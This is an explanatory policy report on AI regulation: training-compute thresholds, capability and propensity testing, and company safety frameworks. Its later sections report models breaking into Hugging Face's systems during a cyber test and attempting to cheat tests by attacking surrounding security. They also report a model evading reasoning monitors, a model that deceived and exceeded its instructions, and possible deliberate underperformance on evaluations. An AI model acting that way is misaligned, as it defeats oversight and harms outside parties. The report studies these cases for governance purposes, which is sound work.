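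Commercial interests may have helped the proxy gain acceptance. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of a conference that the FDA and drug companies organised on whether approval trials should count deaths or extra heartbeats. Several companies supported the cardiologist who led the expert panel, and he discouraged criticism of the theory that suppressing extra beats would save lives. The FDA accepted extra beats as the measure, although some of its staff had doubts. Leefmann assumes Holman's account is correct and does not test it. Cost also made the proxy attractive, and would have done so without pressure from companies.

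An earlier trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, could have served as a warning. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, nine of the 49 patients who took lorcainide in the 1980 trial died, compared with one patient in the placebo group. The investigators attributed the difference to chance. Development of the drug ended for commercial reasons, and the results did not appear in print until 1993, four years after CAST stopped the two other drugs.

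### Four tests for a proxy

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any proxy in a rule:

1. Is the proxy on the causal path to the harm? Lead in the blood is, because the lead itself does the poisoning. Extra heartbeats may have been largely a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would not repair the damage. But a proxy can be on the causal path and still predict poorly. *Early Fungicidal Activity as a Candidate Surrogate Endpoint for All-Cause Mortality* looked at how quickly drugs clear a fungus that causes a deadly form of meningitis. The fungus is plainly part of the cause, yet the trials did not consistently show that treatments which cleared it faster also saved lives.

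2. Has anyone checked the proxy against outcomes? A correlation is a start, but the stronger check is whether the outcome changes when someone changes the proxy. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* counts blood pressure among the well-established surrogates and blood sugar among the doubtful ones. The diabetes drug rosiglitazone lowered blood sugar effectively, but European regulators later took it off the market over risks to the heart. Researchers often skip this check. In an analysis of 626 trials, 17% used a surrogate as their main outcome, and only a third of those discussed whether it was valid. For an AI rule, the corresponding check would be whether models above a threshold go on to cause more harm than models below it, and whether a developer that brings a model below the threshold has actually made it safer.

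3. Does the proxy still hold once people aim at it? Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when officials use them for control. The usual worry is cheating, but the doctors who prescribed encainide were honestly trying to save lives, and their proxy failed anyway. Lead in petrol holds up better, because a refiner can only reduce the lead per gallon by using less lead. Even then, a refiner might replace lead with another poison. Before banning an additive outright, the EPA therefore had to find that the likely substitutes would not be as dangerous. An AI developer would have more room to manoeuvre if it could lower a model's test score without removing the dangerous ability.

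4. Is there a duty to confirm the proxy or withdraw the rule? Encainide and flecainide were already on sale when CAST began, and the US government paid for the trial. Without that decision, doctors might have gone on prescribing them for years. Accelerated approval puts the duty on the company, although Makena shows how slowly it can work. The EU's antibiotic ban had a weaker safeguard. As Segnana notes, the Council described the ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further investigation, which is not the same as a deadline.

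A proxy for harm is harder to confirm, because no regulator would release dangerous AI models at random to create a comparison group. In the Benzene case, Stevens suggested a partial solution. OSHA could monitor and medically test workers exposed to less benzene than the limit allowed, and lower the limit if they were at risk. An AI regulator could similarly track incidents involving models just below a threshold, but this would only detect thresholds that are too lenient. To learn whether a threshold is too strict, the regulator would have to relax it for some models and track the results.

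## Does training compute tell regulators which models are dangerous?

The frontier AI laws of the EU and three US states use training compute to determine which models they cover. A regulator can estimate this compute from a model's size and the amount of its training data, before anyone has tested what the model can do.

### How to estimate training compute

For language models, researchers use a rule of thumb:

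training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, mostly its weights. Tokens are the pieces of text it processes, often a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

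In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, which it had trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 38 trillion trillion operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 five months later. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, because it sends each token through a few of its many specialised parts. The formula therefore needs the 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

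6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 in the state laws. DeepSeek-V3 is below both. Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion of its parameters to estimate its training compute would get about 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and over the EU's threshold.

A developer can also calculate the number of operations from its hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Heim and Leonie Koessler, uses the example of Nvidia's A100, an older chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At full speed, 10,000 of these chips would reach 10^25 operations in a little over five weeks and 10^26 in about a year. Real training takes longer because chips rarely run at full speed.

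There is no standard method for measuring training compute. Heim and Koessler think the details matter little, because the compute used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 20% error changes the date when the leading models cross a threshold by less than two months. But the DeepSeek example shows that a mistake about what to count can cause an error far larger than 20%. Outsiders also often can't use the formula, because many companies don't publish the size of their models or the amount of training data.

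### Where the legal thresholds are

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | None | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | In force |
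| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, unless its provider persuades the European Commission that the model is an exception. The Commission can also apply this label to a model below the threshold. The training total includes compute used for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of chosen examples) and for generating artificial training data.

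The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but it has not done so. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Luca Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. An amending law in July postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but did not roll back anything already in force, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable a few days later (Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026)), and the text of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu still sets the threshold at 10^25.

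The three state laws share nearly the same definitions. California's came first, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that its compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) or other material modification. A company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations has some duties whatever its revenue, and heavier ones if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

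New York's frontier AI law originally covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses California's revenue test, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which that state's governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

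No federal law sets a compute threshold, and the voluntary federal scheme leaves the definition of a covered model to the director of the National Security Agency.

The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds were set to catch the largest models of the time and their successors, not because models had turned out to be dangerous at those levels. The Commission said it chose its threshold because the capabilities of models above it were "not yet well enough understood". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports about 20 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and no known models above 10^26.

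### The case for compute as a first filter

Training compute gives regulators a rough idea of a model's general ability but doesn't show when a particular dangerous ability will appear. The argument for using it starts from scaling laws, statistical relationships between the resources that go into a model and how well it performs. As developers increase compute, parameters and data together, the error in a model's predictions, called its loss, falls fairly smoothly. Its abilities also improve, but less predictably. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives an example from the development of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Smaller versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, and then the scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come partly from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Regulators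 face the same difficulty either way, because a recipe for a weapon may be useless until it is fully correct.

Training compute gives only a rough idea of which models are dangerous, but Heim and Koessler think that is enough for a first filter. Compute is available early and easy to calculate, and a company that rents out the chips can confirm the total without learning how the model works. A high threshold also exempts universities and small firms, because only well-funded developers can afford that much compute. The number is hard to manipulate because a developer that cuts compute will usually end up with a weaker model, which should also be less dangerous.

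Regulators would use training compute only to choose which models to examine, and would then use capability tests to decide which safeguards those models need. They could require some precautions straight away, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

If regulators use a compute threshold to decide which models to test, a false positive does little harm, since the developer only has to run some unnecessary tests. But a dangerous model below the threshold may never be tested. The case for using compute therefore depends on how many dangerous models fall below the threshold.

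### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in a 2024 essay that compute is a poor and unstable guide to risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which summarises her argument for policymakers, separates the assumption that more compute makes a model more capable from the assumption that a more capable model is more dangerous.

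Cohere argues that training compute is a weak proxy for both a model's capability and its risk. Developers can improve a model by removing duplicates from its training data, fine-tuning it, giving it access to tools or designing a better architecture, often with little or no extra compute. In some studies, models got worse at particular tasks as compute increased. Cohere argues that risk also depends on what is in the training data, where people use the model and how much work went into making it safe. It contrasts compute with low birth weight, which doctors have good evidence to link to harm in babies. Cohere warns that a weak proxy encourages developers to stay under the threshold instead of making their models safer.

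Some of Cohere's examples are less persuasive than they seem. In one example, Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a system that recognised cats in images, and a year later other researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. This mostly shows graphics chips are faster and cheaper for this work. Compute thresholds are based on the number of operations, not chips, so the change would hardly affect whether a system crossed one.

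Cohere also notes that Llama-3 8B, a small Meta model, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has about 22 times as many parameters. The gap in training compute was smaller, because Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. By the formula, Llama-3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10^24, roughly five times as much. A fivefold reduction in compute within a year is still a serious problem for a fixed threshold.

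Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay raises relevant challenges but lacks nuance about what a threshold is for and describes the existing rules inaccurately. Both sides regard compute as an imperfect proxy for risk, want other measures alongside it, and want regulators to update the threshold. But Hooker thought thresholds might quickly become obsolete, while Heim and Koessler expected the relationship between compute and risk to weaken gradually.

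### How capable models end up below a threshold

The two models from 2024 support Hooker's argument. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and in DeepSeek's own tests it scored higher on most benchmarks. The threshold for the EU's presumption was supposed to pick out the more capable models, but it would cover Llama and miss DeepSeek-V3. One pair of models can't show how often this happens, and benchmark scores don't measure danger.

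*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports an estimate that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months. If that rate has held since October 2023, when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, compute needs would have fallen by a factor of about 19 by December 2026. A model that needed 10^26 operations then would need roughly 5 × 10^24 now, half the EU's threshold. The estimate is several years old, so the true figure could be quite different.

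Heim and Koessler are right that this kind of progress is gradual, but changing the law is also slow. In California, the Department of Technology may recommend new definitions, but only the Legislature can adopt them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's new AI office does not have to publish its first report, with any recommended changes to the law, until January 2028. If progress continues at the same rate, the saving since 2023 would be about fiftyfold by then.

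Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that can preserve or improve a model's abilities while reducing the compute that counts towards a threshold.

Executive Order 14110 did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted toward its compute threshold. A developer could therefore have trained a model to just below 10^26 operations and then continued on general data as "fine-tuning". The state laws close this gap by counting later training. Heim and Koessler had advised against doing so, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute of pre-training, and about 14% in the largest language-model case they knew of. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so the states' broader definition fits current practice better. But it can still miss large gains in capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training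 can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If a developer gets that gain by adding 1% to the total, the operation count will barely change.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for the possibility that this and similar ways of reusing a model reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A level of ability that would take 5 × 10^26 operations from scratch might then take 5 × 10^25, which is below the state thresholds. New York's original law expressly covered some distilled models, as JD Supra notes, but the amended version has no such clause. All three state laws count modifications to an existing model, but a student is arguably a new model rather than a modified teacher.

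In model expansion, a developer adds parameters to a smaller trained model and continues training, instead of training a large model from scratch. This reduces training compute by 20% to 76%. For a model that would otherwise need 1.5 × 10^26 operations, a 20% reduction leaves 1.2 × 10^26, still above the state thresholds, while a 76% reduction leaves 3.6 × 10^25, well below them. The technique is therefore most useful to a developer whose model would only just cross the threshold.

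Running a finished model is called inference, and a model often does better if it can reason for longer or try a problem many times. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute can usually replace about 99% of the training compute. For mathematics and coding, it can replace more, though the inference compute needed grows even faster. None of the laws in the table counts inference compute, because people use it after training.

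The price of inference limits its commercial value. If an ordinary answer costs five cents, one with 1,000 times the compute costs $50. That is too much for a free chatbot, but a criminal group with one difficult problem to solve could easily pay it. The gap therefore matters most for rare and severe misuse, which is what the state laws are mainly meant to prevent.

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) gives two other reasons why training compute is becoming less informative. Developers can build a modest model into an agent with memory and tools, and they can compress strong models until they run on consumer hardware. Ansari concludes that "training compute determines capability" is now false for the most advanced models. That is convincing, but Heim and Koessler claimed only a correlation, and Ansari accepts that compute thresholds are still useful for choosing which models to examine.

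Companies distil and compress models because small ones are cheaper to run, so a capable model can fall below a compute threshold even if its developer isn't trying to evade the law. Regulators can still reasonably require tests for models trained with a lot of compute, but low training compute is weak evidence that a model is safe.

Small biological models can fall below a general compute threshold, which makes them the clearest case for a separate one. Order 14110 set a threshold for biological models at a thousandth of its general one, but none of the three state laws has an equivalent. Those laws cover only general-purpose models, so they would exclude a specialised biological model even if its training compute exceeded 10^26 operations.

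### How many models the thresholds will cover

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many. They first estimated that the world's total AI compute would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, giving more weight to a published projection of 3.4 than to a historical rate of 6.3. They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

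| Threshold | Public models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (90% range) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 103 to 306 | 165 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 45 to 148 | 81 |

These figures count released models, not those subject to legal duties. Some released models will never reach the European or American market, while companies that modify an existing model could add to the number subject to duties. Kumar and Manning also think their medians are probably too low, because their data leave out less prominent models. A later projection in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* is broadly similar, with a handful of models above 10^26 in mid-2026, about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

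A regulator that can examine 20 models thoroughly may struggle with 165, but a long list does not by itself mean that the threshold catches too many harmless models. A model trained with 10^25 operations doesn't become safer because another company trains one with 10^27. If algorithms keep improving, new models trained with 10^25 operations will be more capable than the first models to reach that level. Heim and Koessler suggest better reasons for raising a threshold, such as tests showing that the models just above it pose little risk, or society becoming better at withstanding attacks. They also think regulators should consider the burden on smaller companies, which will reach any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper.

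If regulators don't update a compute threshold, it will miss a growing number of capable models as algorithms improve. It will also produce more false positives each year if the models just above it turn out to be harmless.

### Alternatives to a fixed number

Regulators could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest. Their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 newly covered models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35, so a regulator could plan its staffing. Cohere has made a similar call for "dynamic" thresholds.

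The weakness of a relative threshold is that a model's legal status depends on what other companies do. Suppose the threshold is one tenth of the largest training run to date. If the largest run uses 5 × 10^26 operations this year and 2 × 10^27 next year, the threshold rises from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. A new model trained with 10^26 operations would be covered this year but not next year, although it could do just as much damage. A developer would also need to know the size of its competitors' largest runs, which they may keep secret. Relative thresholds are better suited to allocating a regulator's limited time than to identifying dangerous models.

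*Frontier AI Auditing* uses performance instead of compute, defining a frontier system as one no more than a year behind the best. That definition would have covered DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 despite its low training compute. But somebody has to decide which tests count as performance, and the developer learns only after training whether its model is covered.

Another option is to regulate companies instead of individual models. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors examine a company as a whole, because harm can come from poor security, bad decisions or a model that the company uses only internally. This would also make distillation less of a loophole, at least when the same company owns both the teacher and student models.

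The American revenue test does little to achieve this, since it applies only to a company that has already trained a model above 10^26 operations. Revenue is also a better measure of what a company can afford than of how dangerous its models are. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no sales could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and avoid the heavier duties. New York's original spending test would probably have covered it, because training on that scale would cost well over $100 million. In the findings of SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's lawmakers acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and may require further legislation.

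Regulators could also use capability scores. An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, combined them with compute. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the draft would have covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to do as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The compute threshold would have fallen automatically as algorithms improved. But developers would have had to predict their models' scores before training, and they could have argued about which benchmarks to use. The final bill went back to a fixed number of operations, together with a minimum training cost.

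*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes keeping a compute threshold and using broad capability tests to adjust it. The regulator would lower the threshold whenever a model matched the performance of earlier models with less compute. If the threshold had been set at the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3's results would have justified lowering it to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The new threshold would cover other models as efficient as DeepSeek-V3, but also every inefficient model trained with the same compute. The list of covered models would grow even faster than Kumar and Manning forecast, and the regulator would still need a way to tell which of them had dangerous abilities.

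## How does a dangerous capability test trigger safeguards?

Training compute can help a regulator choose which models to examine, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the procedure that the largest developers' safety frameworks rely on. For a cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity, it might go like this:

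1. Testers describe a path to severe harm. An attacker finds a flaw in a power company's software that its makers don't know about (a zero-day), writes a program to exploit it, breaks in, reaches the computers that control the grid and shuts them down.
2. They pick an ability that should appear earlier on that path. A model will probably learn to exploit published flaws before it can find and exploit new ones.
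3. They design a task that stands in for this ability. They might collect 20 recently published flaws in a web browser and ask the model to write a working exploit for each.
4. They try to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They give it tools, time and repeated attempts, and preferably use a version that its developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests.
5. They compare the result with a capability threshold. The company may have decided beforehand that ten working exploits out of 20 is too many.
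6. The company applies the safeguard that it promised for that level, such as better protection of the weights or a delay to the release.

A low score on a dangerous capability test is reassuring only if a model that fails the test could not cause the harm another way. For example, a model that is bad at exploiting browsers might still get into a power company's systems by tricking an employee into revealing a password.

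Elicitation can greatly change a test's result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Other researchers then gave it better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. It exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A high score therefore shows that a model can do at least that much, but a low score may mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough or that the model underperformed on purpose.

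### Whether the warning comes early enough

The procedure assumes that the earlier ability appears long enough before the dangerous one for the company to act. The minimum is

gap between the two abilities ≥ time between tests + time needed to prepare safeguards.

Suppose a company tests its models every three months for an ability expected to appear before a dangerous one, and needs two months to prepare safeguards. If the earlier ability appears the day after a test, the company discovers it about three months later and has safeguards ready after about five. If the dangerous ability appears in the fourth month, the safeguards come too late.

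Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify this assumption. The gap may be shorter than expected, or a single improvement, such as better scaffolding, may produce both abilities at once.

OpenAI's experience with cyberattacks is more encouraging. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on an exercise in breaking into practice systems, and a newer model scored 76% in November. OpenAI began planning as though every new model could reach "High", the second-highest level in its framework. It first treated a released model as High in February 2026, and six months later it could no longer exclude the top level, "Critical", for a model called Astra. OpenAI therefore had warning, but it still had to pause some work on Astra because that work did not yet meet the stricter security rules. One sequence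 in one field can't show that the next dangerous ability will be detected as early.

### Three companies' cyber thresholds

Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in July 2026. The companies had set very different ones:

| Company and level | Version | What reaches the threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
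| OpenAI, High | April 2025 | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | April 2025 | Finding and exploiting zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal | None |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
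| Anthropic | February 2026 | No cyber threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy | None |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also do so during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it used the same levels for the models it launched in November.

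An earlier version of Anthropic's policy described dangerous cyber abilities but left the exact threshold and safeguards undecided. The February 2026 version dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for these abilities and covers cyber risks in a separate document published to comply with California's law, but its main policy does not commit it to particular safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of cyber ability.

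OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $200 million. If a new model raises the success rate to 3%, the total rises by $100 million, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether that increase is "severe". OpenAI would ask whether the model can automate such attacks, regardless of how many criminals are likely to use it.

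The estimated harm also depends on the baseline. If criminals already had a rival's model that raised their success rate to 2.9%, the new model would add only $10 million to the harm that existing AI tools cause. Measured against existing tools, each new model could look nearly harmless even as total harm kept growing. Google DeepMind avoids this problem by using a world without generative AI as its baseline.

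A threshold based on added harm is closer to what regulators care about, but laboratory tests can provide only part of what is needed to estimate that harm. A capability threshold is easier to test but can still be vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, called the High threshold for cyber vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also warned that AI might help human attackers enormously before it could automate their work, a danger that a threshold based on automation could miss.

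### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and used its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for the first time. Its policy required them for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. In one of its tests, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small, and planning to acquire a weapon is much easier than acquiring one. But Opus 4 was the first Anthropic model for which the company could not rule out this level of risk.

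It therefore added automatic filters that check conversations for help with such weapons, and more than 100 security controls to make the weights harder to steal. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow a thief because the weights are a very large file.

These safeguards had little effect on ordinary users. If Opus 4 was harmless, Anthropic had spent money on unnecessary security and its filters had wrongly blocked some legitimate biology questions. But if Anthropic had waited for proof that the model was dangerous, the first evidence might have been an attack. The decision was easy to defend because the safeguards were narrow and Anthropic could relax them later.

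### OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also began with uncertainty but later collected stronger evidence. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model for risky actions wherever it worked as an agent.

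By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in the training data. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws published more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

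Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. The model built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a particular file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

This evidence is unusually close to the threshold, because the experts tested Astra on real software and on nearly the same ability the threshold describes. OpenAI still had to judge whether success against a few systems showed that Astra could attack "many". A Critical rating meant delay and expense, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to avoid it. Its decision to give that rating is therefore more credible than a finding that the model was safe would have been. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, later reported test results that supported the rating.

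The rating did not depend on any harm Astra had caused, but OpenAI had recently seen other models cause harm. Agents running one of its cyber tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the early findings about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the break-in and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored work required. The capability test alone might not have led OpenAI to accept these delays and the extra computing.

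OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September despite its Critical rating, because the company decided that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters were meant to catch the rest. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitoring of its written reasoning when testers instructed it to, and that this reasoning had become less revealing than its predecessor's. This weakens the case for release, because OpenAI was relying on monitoring as one of its safeguards.

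Companies can also reach opposite conclusions about whether to slow down. OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to continue (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back for instructions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the company had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help.

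This decision came from what GPT-6.1 Astra tended to do, not from a capability threshold. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the highest cyber level less than four weeks earlier, so high ability alone would not have kept its successor off the market. Researchers call what a model tends to do its propensity, and they test for it by giving the model chances to misbehave. In one such test, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

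Propensity tests have a similar weakness to capability tests. Barnett and Thiergart point out that propensity tests can reveal bad behaviour but can't provide strong evidence that a model will behave well, since it may act differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's capability levels don't specify how much deception is too much, so the company had to make that judgement itself, and outsiders would have found it hard to predict.

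### What "cannot rule out" does to the burden of proof

A company can add safeguards only when tests show that a model is dangerous, or it can add them unless it can rule out the danger. If the evidence is inconclusive, the company can release the model without the safeguards under the first rule but must add them under the second. The second rule therefore puts the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted this burden voluntarily, whereas OSHA lost the Benzene case after putting a similar burden on industry.

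If tests can never prove that a model lacks an ability, a company can never strictly rule that ability out, and almost any capable model would meet the standard. The standard can distinguish between models only if "rule out" means that the probability that the model has the ability is low enough.

Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and a good test catches 18 of them without flagging any harmless ones. Of the 82 models that pass, two are dangerous, or about 2%. If the company accepts up to a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, it can rule out the danger for any model that passes. A poor test that catches only ten of the dangerous models leaves ten among the 90 that pass, or 11%, so the company can't rule it out. A company that wants to avoid unnecessary safeguards has a reason to improve its tests.

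But as models become more capable, a larger share of them will be dangerous. If 60 of the 100 are dangerous and the good test still catches 90% of them, six of the 46 models that pass (13%) are dangerous. The company can then no longer rule out the danger for any of the 46.

So far, the standard has distinguished between some models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and Sonnet 4 without them on the same day, and it ruled out the next level, ASL-4, for both. The objection that the standard doesn't separate leading models has become stronger since then. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both models OpenAI launched on 17 November were rated Critical for cyberattacks and High for biological and chemical risks. If every leading model reaches the same level, the standard becomes a general rule for leading models.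 Such a rule may be reasonable for cheap safeguards or a short pause while testers collect more evidence, as with Astra in August. It is a poor basis for an indefinite ban unless the company or regulator states what evidence would be enough to lift the ban.

Barnett and Thiergart would go much further, with regulators making developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the justification is inadequate. They think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, so a strict version of their rule would probably stop work on the most advanced models. OpenAI has moved some way towards accepting the burden of proof during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that structured safety documentation should be required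 before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

### How laws make these plans binding

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it will do if so. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident, but it lets companies set the capability thresholds. If a company doesn't follow its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois will have similar requirements from January 2027.

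The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them and to assess and reduce the risks. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice, which details these duties, agree to define levels of risk in advance, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and send their frameworks and test reports to the European Commission. The Commission can fine a provider that violates the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

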